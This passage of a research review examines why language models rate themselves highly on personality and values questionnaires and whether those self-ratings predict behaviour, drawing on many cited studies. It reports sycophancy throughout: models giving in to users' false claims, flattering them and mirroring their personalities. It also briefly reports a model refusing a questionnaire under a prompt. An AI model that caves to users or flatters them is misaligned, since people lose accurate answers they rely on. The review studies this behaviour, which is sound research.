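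Although Han and colleagues discuss pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF as separate stages, they compared models only before and after all of the later training. Song and colleagues' pairs also allow only this comparison. These comparisons are good evidence that something in the later training shifts many models' answers, but they can't show that rewards for preferred replies are responsible.

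### Base models that ignore the statement

Part of the shift may come from base models whose answers don't depend on the statement. If a base model always picks the first option, it scores 5 in one order and 1 in the opposite order, so its average is the midpoint, 3, on every statement. Once instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to the statement, its score can move away from the midpoint even if training never rewards sounding kind.

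Gemma3-4B may be such a case. Eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that depends on which value an item targets, was .194 for its base version on the original values questionnaire. Assigning the items to values at random would give about .231. The base model's answers therefore showed no sign of distinguishing between the values, which makes the increases of more than 2 points hard to interpret. Eta-squared was .485 to .499 for the other three base models, so their answers did depend on what the items were about. For two of them, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores on the three prosocial scales still rose by an average of 0.93 and 0.82 points after tuning.

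The same problem affects *RealBehavior*. The two earlier models gave mostly neutral answers, and only text-davinci-003 began to use the extreme options. Its scores could be higher partly because it gave fewer neutral answers.

Better attention to the items can explain why scores move away from the midpoint, but not why they move in the flattering direction. A model that starts responding to the content of "Insult people" could in principle agree with it, so something in the pretraining text or the later training must make disagreement more likely.

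### What pretraining already supplies

Some of the pattern in a model's answers may be present before alignment training. On the values questionnaire, the base and tuned versions in three of Song and colleagues' four pairs ranked the ten values in similar orders, with rank correlations of .85 to .88. The exception was again Gemma3-4B, at .15. The other three base models already had much of the ordering that people might attribute to alignment, even where tuning raised their prosocial scores.

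Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that alignment training builds partly on representations formed in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to a trait. The researchers extracted vectors from Olmo 3 7B at different points in pretraining and added them to a later, instruction-tuned version of the model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no reliable effect. Vectors from about 3 trillion tokens (roughly halfway through pretraining) onward made the tuned model express the trait more strongly, by 8.5 to 13 points on the scale used to score its output. The tuned model evidently still responds to a representation formed before any alignment training, but this doesn't show that the base model would claim the trait on a questionnaire.

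Pretraining and alignment training are compatible explanations, because preference training reweights answers that a model has already learned to give. If pretraining makes "agree" somewhat likely after a flattering statement, a mild reward can make it the usual answer. How much each contributes is uncertain and probably varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on any of the three prosocial scales, while Gemma3-27B changed by nearly a point.

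### Deliberate character training and model size

Developers can also train a character deliberately, for example with conversations in which the model describes itself as curious and calm. High scores can then come directly from training on self-description, rather than from training on conduct that also changes how the model describes itself. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't distinguish these two causes, because both would produce the same rise in scores.

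Deliberate training can move questionnaire scores. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of making a model express more or less of a trait, including further training on examples and on preferences. Both kinds of training worked well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but less well on open-ended answers to everyday situations and on a measure of the language the models used. A developer who checked a trained character only with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how much the model's other writing had changed. The detailed results are for extraversion, but the paper reports consistent trends for the other traits. It also notes that models start out high in agreeableness, which can leave little room to raise it.

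Larger models may also get higher scores because they are better at recognizing tests. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, in *LLMs and Personalities*, found that scores change more predictably with model size when the prompt assigns the assistant persona. Size is a serious problem for comparisons between generations of models, but not between the base and tuned versions of one model, which have the same number of parameters. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it examined showed signs of earlier exposure to inventories such as the BFI-44. If that exposure came from pretraining, both versions would share it, but tuning could still change how a model uses what it recognizes.

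### Obvious items and disguised ones

Song and colleagues tested this possibility by giving both versions of each model the original values questionnaire and the rewritten one that disguises the target values. The table shows the average eta-squared for the four pairs:

| Items | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .417 | .613 |
| Disguised | .453 | .447 |

On the original items, tuning increased the share of the variation that depends on the target value in all four pairs. The average excess over the .231 expected by chance roughly doubled, from .186 to .382. On the disguised items, the average barely changed. The base models' share was about the same on both sets of items, but the tuned models' share was much higher on the original items, where the value was easy to see.

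This suggests that tuning does more than teach models to follow the format. Both sets of items use the same rating scale and scoring method, so a general improvement in answering should have helped with both. The result also holds without Gemma3-4B, with an average change of .152 on the original items and −.038 on the disguised ones.

The small number of models limits the statistical evidence. If disguising the items didn't change the effect of tuning, each pair would be equally likely to show a larger effect on the original items or on the disguised ones. Four pairs have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of outcomes, and only one has the larger effect on the original items every time. The smallest possible one-sided *p* is therefore 1/16, or .0625, which is above the usual .05 threshold. Song and colleagues obtained this minimum value. A fifth pair would lower the minimum to about .031.

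A more serious limitation is that the effect did not appear on the Big Five. On the original BFI-44, average eta-squared was .379 before tuning and .361 after it. Eta-squared rose from .276 to .552 for Gemma3-27B but fell from .686 to .324 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The difference between original and disguised items went in the predicted direction in only two of the four pairs. Tuning did not push every personality answer to its flattering end, since that would have brought eta-squared close to 1. Agreeableness still rose in all four pairs, so tuning can raise a trait's average without making the answers to its items more uniform.

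Eta-squared would be just as high if a model consistently rated power and wealth as its highest values, so it also doesn't measure how flattering the answers are. The cue test shows that tuning makes the values answers depend more on visible cues, and the separate increase in benevolence and universalism shows the direction in which some of those answers moved.

### Whether conduct and self-description change together

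If rewarding a model for kind replies also changes how it describes itself, a model that became more likely to write benevolent replies should also rate benevolence as more important to itself. Song and colleagues could check this because they had a second profile for each model, called the generation profile. A value scores higher in this profile if the model assigns a higher probability to the prepared replies associated with that value in their realistic exchanges.

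Tuning raised prosocial scores on the questionnaires in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the generation profiles, it raised them in seven and lowered them in five, and the average change was zero.

The researchers also compared the changes across all ten values. They standardized each profile and subtracted the base version from the tuned one, which gives a list of ten changes for the questionnaire, *a*, and another for the generation profile, *b*. The cosine similarity of the two lists is

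$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_v a_v b_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v a_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v b_v^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same values rose and fell in the same proportions, and −1 means they moved in exactly opposite ways. A cosine of 0 means the changes are unrelated overall, although some values may still move together. For example, if benevolence, power and tradition changed by +1, −1 and 0 in one profile and by +1, +1 and −2 in the other, the cosine would be 0 even though benevolence rose in both.

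Within the four pairs, the cosines ranged from −.30 to +.14 and averaged −.10. For ten-value profiles standardized in this way, random changes would typically give cosines between about −.33 and +.33, so the average is what we would expect if the two kinds of change were unrelated. The generation profiles changed in similar ways from one model to another, with an average cosine of .78, so their changes were not random.

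This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which training gives a model one general tendency toward kindness that shows up in both its replies and its self-descriptions. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which training on replies teaches a model to associate the assistant's role with approved words, so that it agrees with statements containing those words even though the values in its replies change in other ways. It is also consistent with deliberate training in self-description, or anything else that affects ratings separately from replies.

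The result isn't decisive, partly because the questionnaire rankings hardly changed in three of the four pairs. A small change in relative scores may be mostly noise, which brings a cosine closer to 0. Standardizing also removes any rise that all ten values share. The generation profile adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a reply without adjusting for length, so part of the shared change across models could come from how tuning affects the probability of longer replies. And the probability of a prepared reply only approximates what a model would write itself.

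Jeong (2026) adds a small piece of evidence with *MTI*, a system that profiles models by their behavior in structured scenarios. Compliance, resilience under stress and sensitivity to context all shifted between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1. Sociality, the effort a model puts into relationships without being asked, stayed about the same, though a general increase in warmth ought to have raised it. This is a single pair of models, and Jeong treats the finding as a hypothesis for further work.

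### What checkpoints from each stage could settle

A better test would give the same questionnaire to one model after every stage of its training. Saved versions, called checkpoints, already make this possible for some open models. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), researchers studying emotion concepts used checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from pretraining, from supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The explanations make different predictions about when personality scores should move:

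| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Flattering self-descriptions in pretraining text | Scores already favor the desirable pole at the last pretraining checkpoint |
| Better format-following | Most of the change comes with supervised fine-tuning, and answers to neutral factual statements improve at the same time |
| Rewards for preferred replies | Scores rise again after preference optimization, when the model can already follow the format |
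| Deliberate character training | Scores rise at whichever stage includes examples of self-description |

To check whether a model can use the rating scale, a researcher could ask it to rate "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Brazil" on the same five-point scale. If a base checkpoint can't distinguish these, its personality scores near the midpoint mean very little. If it can, and preference optimization then raises its agreeableness scores without improving its factual answers, the rise is unlikely to come from better format-following. Testing each checkpoint with disguised items and realistic requests would show whether the dependence on obvious cues appears at the same stage, and whether the model's replies change along with its ratings.

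Comparing checkpoints could show at which stage the scores change, but not fully explain why. Each stage builds on the one before, and a stage that contains both ordinary conversations and self-descriptions could raise scores through either. To test whether rewarding conduct is enough to raise scores, researchers would have to repeat the preference stage from the same starting checkpoint without any examples in which the model describes itself. If the scores still rose, training on conduct would have changed how the model describes itself.

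Testing the pretraining explanation requires a similar experiment that varies the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does this, then tests the base models on eight thousand multiple-choice questions about the Big Five and the dark traits. It records the most probable letter, so the models don't need to know how to hold a conversation. Any difference between these base models must come from pretraining, because they have had no alignment training.

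## Whether sycophancy explains the high scores

Language models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy might also explain the high questionnaire scores, because a model that rates itself 5 for kindness is giving a pleasing answer, as it does when it endorses a user's mistaken opinion.

### What counts as sycophancy

A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to what a particular user seems to want. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces research on sycophancy to two papers. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants on free-form writing, looking for replies that matched the user's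 views, gave way to the user's factual claims or copied the user's mistakes.

To measure sycophancy on factual questions, researchers need questions that the model answers correctly when no one states an opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the answer. Trying more wrong opinions per question can raise this rate. If each one independently had a 10% chance of changing an answer, trying one would give a rate of 10% and trying three would give about 27%.

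Current models are still sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave participants more supporting than opposing considerations, and on average every model agreed with them and flattered them. The upward trend since 2024 was small and not statistically significant (*p* = .136). But researchers don't all mean the same thing by "sycophancy". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites an expert survey by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, who call AI sycophancy "a fragmented construct" in their title.

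### A questionnaire with nobody to please

Unlike sycophancy, socially desirable responding doesn't depend on who is asking. Suppose a model is told that one user admires gentle assistants and another admires blunt ones, and its agreeableness score is 4.6 for the first user and 4.2 for the second. Sycophancy can explain the gap of 0.4 points, but not why the average, 4.4, is so far above the midpoint.

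A plain questionnaire doesn't mention a user, so the model has no stated wish to follow. Sycophancy could still be linked to high scores in three ways. Preference training might produce both. The prompt might imply what the asker hopes to hear. Or sycophantic behavior might count as a virtue on agreeableness items, which would give a compliant model a high score.

### A shared origin in preference training

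*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) summarizes the usual argument that training on people's judgments of replies can reward agreement along with helpfulness, because people often prefer replies that validate them. If the same training also raises models' self-ratings, it could explain both the sycophancy and the high scores.

There is experimental evidence that training for warmth can increase sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, the models became substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint said that such training "makes" models more sycophantic. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites,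 says only that it "can".

It is less clear whether questionnaire scores rise for the same reason. Song and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed both models' self-ratings and the values in their replies, but the two changes were unrelated. Han and colleagues found little or no association between self-reported agreeableness and sycophantic behavior. However, a common cause could still produce only a weak association. If the strength of preference training correlated at .50 with both sycophancy and agreeableness scores, and nothing else connected sycophancy with those scores, they would correlate with each other at only .25.

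Sycophancy and the high scores could plausibly come from the same training, but that wouldn't mean sycophancy causes the high scores. Training a model to stop giving in to users might leave its self-ratings unchanged.

### What the asker might hope to hear

A model could also infer a wish that the prompt doesn't state. Someone who asks an assistant about its character probably hopes that it is kind and careful. Suppose a model treats an unknown asker as 80% likely to want a warm assistant and 20% likely to want a blunt one, and would score 4.6 for the first and 3.4 for the second. Its expected agreeableness score is then

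$$.80 \times 4.6 + .20 \times 3.4 = 4.36$$

This would be sycophancy toward an imagined typical user. But a typical user approves of roughly what society in general approves of, so on a plain questionnaire this explanation predicts the same answers as socially desirable responding. The predictions differ only when the prompt describes a user with unusual wishes.

In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) tested whether the user's personality affects a chatbot's questionnaire answers. They had GPT-4o mini play users with exaggerated personalities, such as a chronic cynic, in situations like complaining to a company. Seven models each served as the chatbot in 1,000 conversations. The chatbot answered the 50-item IPIP questionnaire before the conversation and again afterward, with the conversation in its prompt.

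The chatbots' self-ratings moved toward the users' personalities. Averaged across models, the correlation between the user's score and the change in the chatbot's score was .38 for agreeableness and .34 for conscientiousness. Telling GPT-4o mini not to take on the user's personality did not significantly reduce the effect. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* also describes mirroring in the internal activity of Gemma-2-27B, so the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers.

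The effect on scores was modest. The changes in agreeableness had a standard deviation of 5.64 points on a scale from 10 to 50. A user one standard deviation more agreeable than average therefore raised the chatbot's score by roughly .38 × 5.64 = 2.1 points, or about 0.2 points on the usual 1 to 5 scale.

Mirroring a user is also different from pleasing one. A cynical user may prefer a cheerful assistant, and a model may continue in the tone of a conversation whatever the user wants. One result doesn't look like mirroring, since the chatbot's agreeableness score tended to rise more when the user was less emotionally stable (the correlation between the user's stability and the change was −.30). Upset customers probably receive soothing replies, and a model that then rates itself as sympathetic may be describing what it has just written.

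### Compliance that counts as agreeableness

Agreeableness includes cooperation and a preference for avoiding conflict. A model that abandons a correct answer as soon as a user objects is, in a sense, avoiding conflict. A high agreeableness score may therefore describe its conduct accurately, even though the conduct is undesirable.

Rehani and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this explanation. They developed a scale to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer, such as those about personal problems and moral dilemmas. In two of their studies, 291 and 295 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view.

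The readers then rated the chatbot on eight items about uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. They also rated its empathy and its Big Five traits. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the overall sycophancy score:

| Readers' rating of the chatbot | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .32 | .24 |
| Agreeableness | .47 | .26 |
| Extraversion | .27 | .16 |
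| Openness | .08 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | −.04 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | .00 | .00 |

These are observers' ratings of chatbots, so they show that people tend to see sycophantic conduct as agreeable, but not that a sycophantic model would describe itself that way. Some of the connection comes from the design, because the same reader gave both ratings after a single conversation and some of the chatbots had instructions to be agreeable. Even so, ratings of sycophancy account for only about 7% of the variance in ratings of agreeableness in Study 3.

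The correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism are a bigger problem for this explanation. Readers did not see the more sycophantic chatbots as more diligent or calmer, yet assistant models tend to rate themselves favorably on those traits too. Counting compliance as a virtue could raise agreeableness scores, and perhaps extraversion scores, but it can't explain favorable scores on nearly every trait.

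Shah and colleagues found a closer connection in models that were playing characters. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how well 40 agreeableness items described each character. It then answered, in character, 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic, and the correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at .87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was −.48.

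A correlation of .87 can still mean a small difference in behavior. On a scale from 0 (always disagreeing with the user) to 1 (always agreeing), Llama 3.1 8B averaged .36 without a persona. Across the characters, it averaged .05, with a standard deviation of .08. A character one standard deviation more agreeable would therefore score about .07 higher on this scale. The same persona description also shaped the ratings and the replies. The result shows that many models portray agreeable people as compliant, but not that a model's own high score comes from compliance.

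### Changing the agreeableness score with a prompt

If compliance produces high agreeableness scores, prompts that change a model's compliance should usually change its agreeableness score too. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide data on this from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon Nova Lite, which they chose as examples of stronger and lighter alignment training. They tested each model with no personality prompt, with a prompt for a high level of each Big Five trait, and with a skeptic prompt that favored "correctness over politeness".

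The models did five tasks under each prompt: mathematical reasoning, finding bugs in code, generating ideas, critical analysis and resisting sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a user confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed. There were 20 of these false claims, so each answer is worth 5 percentage points. The models also filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire under each prompt. The table shows their agreeableness scores and how often they agreed with the false claims:

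| Prompt | Claude: agreeableness | Claude: sycophancy | Nova: agreeableness | Nova: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 15% | 4.0 | 30% |
| High openness | 4.0 | 15% | 4.0 | 45% |
| High conscientiousness | 4.0 | 15% | 3.0 | 40% |
| High extraversion | 4.0 | 15% | 4.0 | 50% |
| High agreeableness | 5.0 | 15% | 5.0 | 35% |
| High neuroticism | refused | 20% | 3.5 | 45% |
| Skeptic | 2.5 | 15% | 1.0 | 5% |

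Claude's agreeableness score ranged from 2.5 to 5.0 while its sycophancy rate stayed at 15%, so the prompts changed how it described itself without changing how often it gave in. Nova's results are less clear. Its agreeableness scores and sycophancy rates correlate at .72 across the seven prompts, but at −.29 when the skeptic prompt is excluded. The agreeableness prompt raised Nova's agreeableness score to the maximum but added only one sycophantic answer, while the extraversion prompt added four and left the score unchanged.

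With 20 claims per prompt, these differences are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report *p* = .17 for the increase under the extraversion prompt and *p* = .046 for the decrease under the skeptic prompt. Both values are one-sided, and the two-sided value for the skeptic prompt is about .09. They put more weight on the fact that all five trait prompts raised Nova's rate, which they calculate would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. But all five comparisons use the same control result, so if that result was low by chance, all five prompts would appear to raise the rate.

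Sycophancy may not fully explain the extraversion result. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) found that prompts for high extraversion lowered three models' accuracy by 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues also took their false claims from TruthfulQA. Fitz and colleagues used plain multiple-choice questions, so an extraversion prompt can make a model less accurate even when there is no user opinion to agree with.

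Claude refused to complete the questionnaire under the high-neuroticism prompt, which was meant to produce the least flattering profile, and replied that an AI does not have human personality traits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusal to alignment training. But the prompt had also told Claude to hedge when uncertain and err on the side of caution, so Claude may have been partly following the prompt when it refused. Nova did answer, but its neuroticism score fell from 2.0 without a prompt to 1.0, the lowest possible.

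### Telling the model that the user admires bluntness

A researcher could separate sycophancy from general social desirability by telling the model that the user admires blunt, disagreeable assistants and then giving it a balanced agreeableness scale. The model should score lower than usual if sycophancy explains its high scores, and about the same if general social desirability does.

A drop in the score would show that a stated wish can influence the answers, but not that an unstated wish produced the original high score. The researcher would therefore also need a prompt saying that the user has no preference. If the original score came from guessing what the asker hoped to hear, it should fall here too. Some invented scores show the pattern that each explanation predicts:

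| Explanation | No user described | User admires warmth | User admires bluntness | User has no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward a stated or imagined user | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| General social desirability | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Accurate description of compliant conduct | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The last two rows are identical, so this test can't distinguish a flattering self-description from an accurate one. A shared origin in preference training doesn't lead to a definite prediction, because the same training could produce either response to the user's wishes.

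The main difficulty is that a model may treat "this user admires blunt assistants" as a request to be blunt. A lower agreeableness score might then describe how the model is about to behave. The prompt could reduce this problem by adding that the user wants an accurate account of how the model normally behaves. Another version could attribute the preference to someone who will never see the answers. If the score fell just as much in that version, the drop would be due to the mention of bluntness rather than a tendency to please the reader.

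The researcher should also write each description of the user in several ways, since rewording a prompt can change the scores. If the standard deviation across wordings were 0.3 points, then with 20 wordings per condition the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about $0.3\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.09 points. A fall of more than a point, as in the table, would be easy to distinguish from the effect of wording.

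No published study appears to have run this test. Xing and colleagues varied the user's personality but not what the user wanted from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues instructed the models on what to be like but gave them no information about the user's taste.

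## Whether the scores predict what models do

High scores would be useful if they predicted behavior, whatever their cause. A developer could give a new model a short questionnaire and learn something about how it will treat users. Researchers have tested three ways that scores might predict behavior, and success on one would not guarantee success on the others. Scores might show how models differ, so that the model with the highest agreeableness score is also the most accommodating. They might track changes within one model, so that it is more accommodating in runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. Or they might show which traits are strongest in one model, so that the traits it rates highest are the most visible in its replies.

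### Card games, word associations and moral dilemmas

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, and did four tasks that the researchers adapted from psychology:

| Task | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
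| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Number of cards |
| Bias | Pairs terms for two social groups, such as White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad" | How strongly the pairings favor one group |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and states its confidence twice | Overconfidence, and inconsistency between the two statements |
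| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | How often it switches to the user's view |

For most combinations of trait and task, studies of people suggest which way the trait should shift behavior. Agreeable people, for example, tend to take fewer risks and conform more. Han and colleagues checked whether each model's scores and behavior were related in the same direction. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, matched the human pattern at a rate statistically distinguishable from chance.

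If scores and behavior were unrelated, about 5% of the associations should be significant at the usual threshold, but 24% were. Perhaps the scores are related to behavior, but not in a consistent direction. Or perhaps the method finds too many significant results, which can happen when repeated runs of a model are not independent.

The relationship between agreeableness and sycophancy was inconsistent across models. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six large models (coefficient +6.61), as it does in people, but with less in the six small ones (−10.46). Both results were statistically significant, but the coefficient across all 12 models was +0.91 and not significant.

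The design made a link hard to find. Han and colleagues calculated the agreement rates from a separate regression for each model, so the rates mostly measure whether a model's behavior changes with its scores from run to run. But the questionnaire and the tasks took place in separate conversations, which shared only the system prompt, the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random sampling). The regressions already allowed for the prompt and temperature, and a shared seed doesn't link the conversations, because the same random numbers applied to two different texts lead to unrelated choices. So if a model rated itself as unusually agreeable in one run, there was no reason to expect it to be unusually sycophantic in the matching run, even if its character was perfectly stable. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agreeable models are more sycophantic than disagreeable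 ones.

### Personas change answers more than choices

Persona prompts make a better test because they change self-ratings much more than random sampling does. Han and colleagues gave the models a persona describing agreeableness and measured sycophancy, then gave them one describing self-regulation and measured risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three styles.

They then used logistic regression to test how well the scores predicted whether a model had received the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, a multiplier of 1.03. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across prompt styles, and at least one style had a statistically significant effect. None of the three styles of self-regulation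 persona had a significant effect on risk-taking. In a summary for the ICML conference, Han and colleagues describe the effect of personas on behavior as "much weaker" than on self-description, which fits these figures better than saying there was no effect.

Song and colleagues found a similar gap when they prompted models with demographic personas. The prompts changed the models' questionnaire answers in ways that matched real differences between groups of people, but produced no such changes in the probabilities the models assigned to realistic replies.

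Personas had more effect in other studies. Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts describing a trait changed the text that models wrote in the expected direction. In most of the small models that Shah and colleagues tested, more agreeable characters gave in to users more often. The results may differ because the studies counted different things as behavior. An agreeable persona can make a model write more warmly without changing its position on a moral dilemma. Shah and colleagues' prompts asked the character directly for agreement, and describing a character as agreeable is already close to telling the model to agree.

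### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

Han and colleagues' tasks are far from what most people use chatbots for. Song and colleagues instead used the generation profiles described earlier, in which a trait scores higher if a model assigns higher probability to the prepared replies linked to that trait. They built profiles for eight open models from 104 real requests with five replies each. For each trait, they averaged the log-probabilities of the linked replies to each request, then averaged across requests, so that a request with several linked replies did not count more than the others.

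They then ranked the traits in each profile and compared the rankings within each model. The table gives the average rank correlation across the eight models:

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires with each other | .74 | .77 |
| Longer questionnaire with likely replies | .31 | .26 |
| Shorter questionnaire with likely replies | .28 | .11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the replies. This was true of all eight models for values and seven of the eight for the Big Five. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the length of the replies.

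The Big Five figures are very imprecise, though, because each one compares the order of only five traits. The rank correlation for five traits without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where *d* is the difference between a trait's two ranks. Swapping two neighboring traits lowers it from 1 to .90, and swapping the top and bottom traits lowers it to −.60. Random orderings have a standard deviation of .50, so an average over eight independent models would still have a standard error of about .18. The correlation between the longer Big Five questionnaire and the replies ranged from −.50 for Gemma3-27B to .90 for Qwen3-235B. An average of .26 could easily come from no relation at all, but also from a moderate one.

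The benchmark of .77 is also inflated, because the shorter questionnaire is an abridged version of the longer one and both have the same format. Flattering profiles raise the agreement further, because they always rank neuroticism last. If two questionnaires both ranked neuroticism last and ordered the other four traits at random, their average correlation would be .50.

The values give a clearer result. Correlations between random orderings of ten values have a standard deviation of .33, so the average over eight models has a standard error of about .12. An average correlation of .31 is therefore probably not due to chance, although the models come from only four families and are not fully independent. The values a model endorses seem to be weakly related to the replies to which it assigns high probability. In all eight models, power scored higher relative to the other values in the replies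 than on the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism scored lower. A preference for power is unflattering, so a model that chooses approved answers would probably rank it low when asked directly.

Song and colleagues also tested whether people's scores on the short questionnaires predict how similar they rate the same replies to their own thinking. The researchers used four-fifths of the people to link replies to traits, then tested those links on the rest. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles (*p* = .001). So the weak results for models can't be due entirely to the replies being unrelated to the questionnaires. But the *p*-value doesn't measure how strong the relation is in people, and even a weak relation can reach .001 in a sample of 681.

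### Items written for language models

The Big Five may be the wrong traits for describing language models. Big Five items cover behavior such as going to parties, which chatbots don't do, and miss behavior such as giving unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about how language models behave, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". He gave them to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, with every item in a fresh conversation.

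Of the 300 items, 240 were ordinary statements, and the other 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. A factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted them best. High scorers describe themselves as adapting to the user (responsiveness), staying within the request and withholding judgment (deference), being cautious and refusing requests (guardedness), giving original and opinionated answers (boldness), or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help (verbosity).

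To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. Three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all the replies except those from models of their own provider. The table shows the range of the models' self-ratings and the correlations across the 25 models:

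| Factor | Range of self-ratings | Self with people | Self with AI judges | People with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 1.49 to 3.79 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | 1.01 to 1.98 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | 2.77 to 4.67 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | 2.12 to 4.44 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | 1.81 to 4.35 | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

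The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and people's ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18), and it would be .01 without verbosity. People and AI judges agreed fairly well, so observers could see differences between the replies.

The mismatch between self-ratings and people's ratings is most striking for guardedness, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating for guardedness was slightly below the average across models, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-rating was about two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

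Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation was .40, though the interval from −.18 to .70 includes zero, and the estimate rose to .71 after Contreras corrected for unreliable measurement. Self-rated verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in the replies, and at .35 with how often a model offered further help. If the self-ratings measure anything, they probably measure how much a model adds things nobody requested, rather than how long its replies are.

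For responsiveness, models' self-ratings correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. A developer who used only AI judges would conclude that the scale works. One possible explanation for the gap is that models have learned similar associations with responsiveness, which affect both how they rate themselves and how they rate others. The evidence that the two correlations differ is modest (*p* = .042, without correction for multiple tests). If Contreras had run the same test on five independent factors, chance alone would have produced at least one result below .05 about 23% of the time.

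The statements and the scenarios both ask a model about itself, and Contreras wrote them to measure the same qualities, but their scores had an average correlation of −.067 across models. A model that claimed a tendency in the statements was no more likely to choose the scenario response that showed it.

### Advice and prejudice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested behavior that matches the questionnaire more closely. They took 155 statements from human questionnaires on four traits related to emotional intelligence: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote each statement as a recommendation. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do so. From each recommendation, they generated realistic situations in which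 a user must choose between an action that fits it and one that opposes it.

After three people checked every situation, 2,262 remained. The researchers asked 25 models to recommend a single action in their own words, and another model identified which action each reply recommended. Its labels seem accurate, since they matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked by hand.

Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that models' self-reported values predict their recommendations poorly. For instance, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions. This is a useful test because the statement and the situation have the same content. But a model, like a person, can without contradiction favor caution in general and recommend a quick decision in a particular case. A model that recommends an impulsive trip to a user is also giving advice, not behaving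 impulsively itself.

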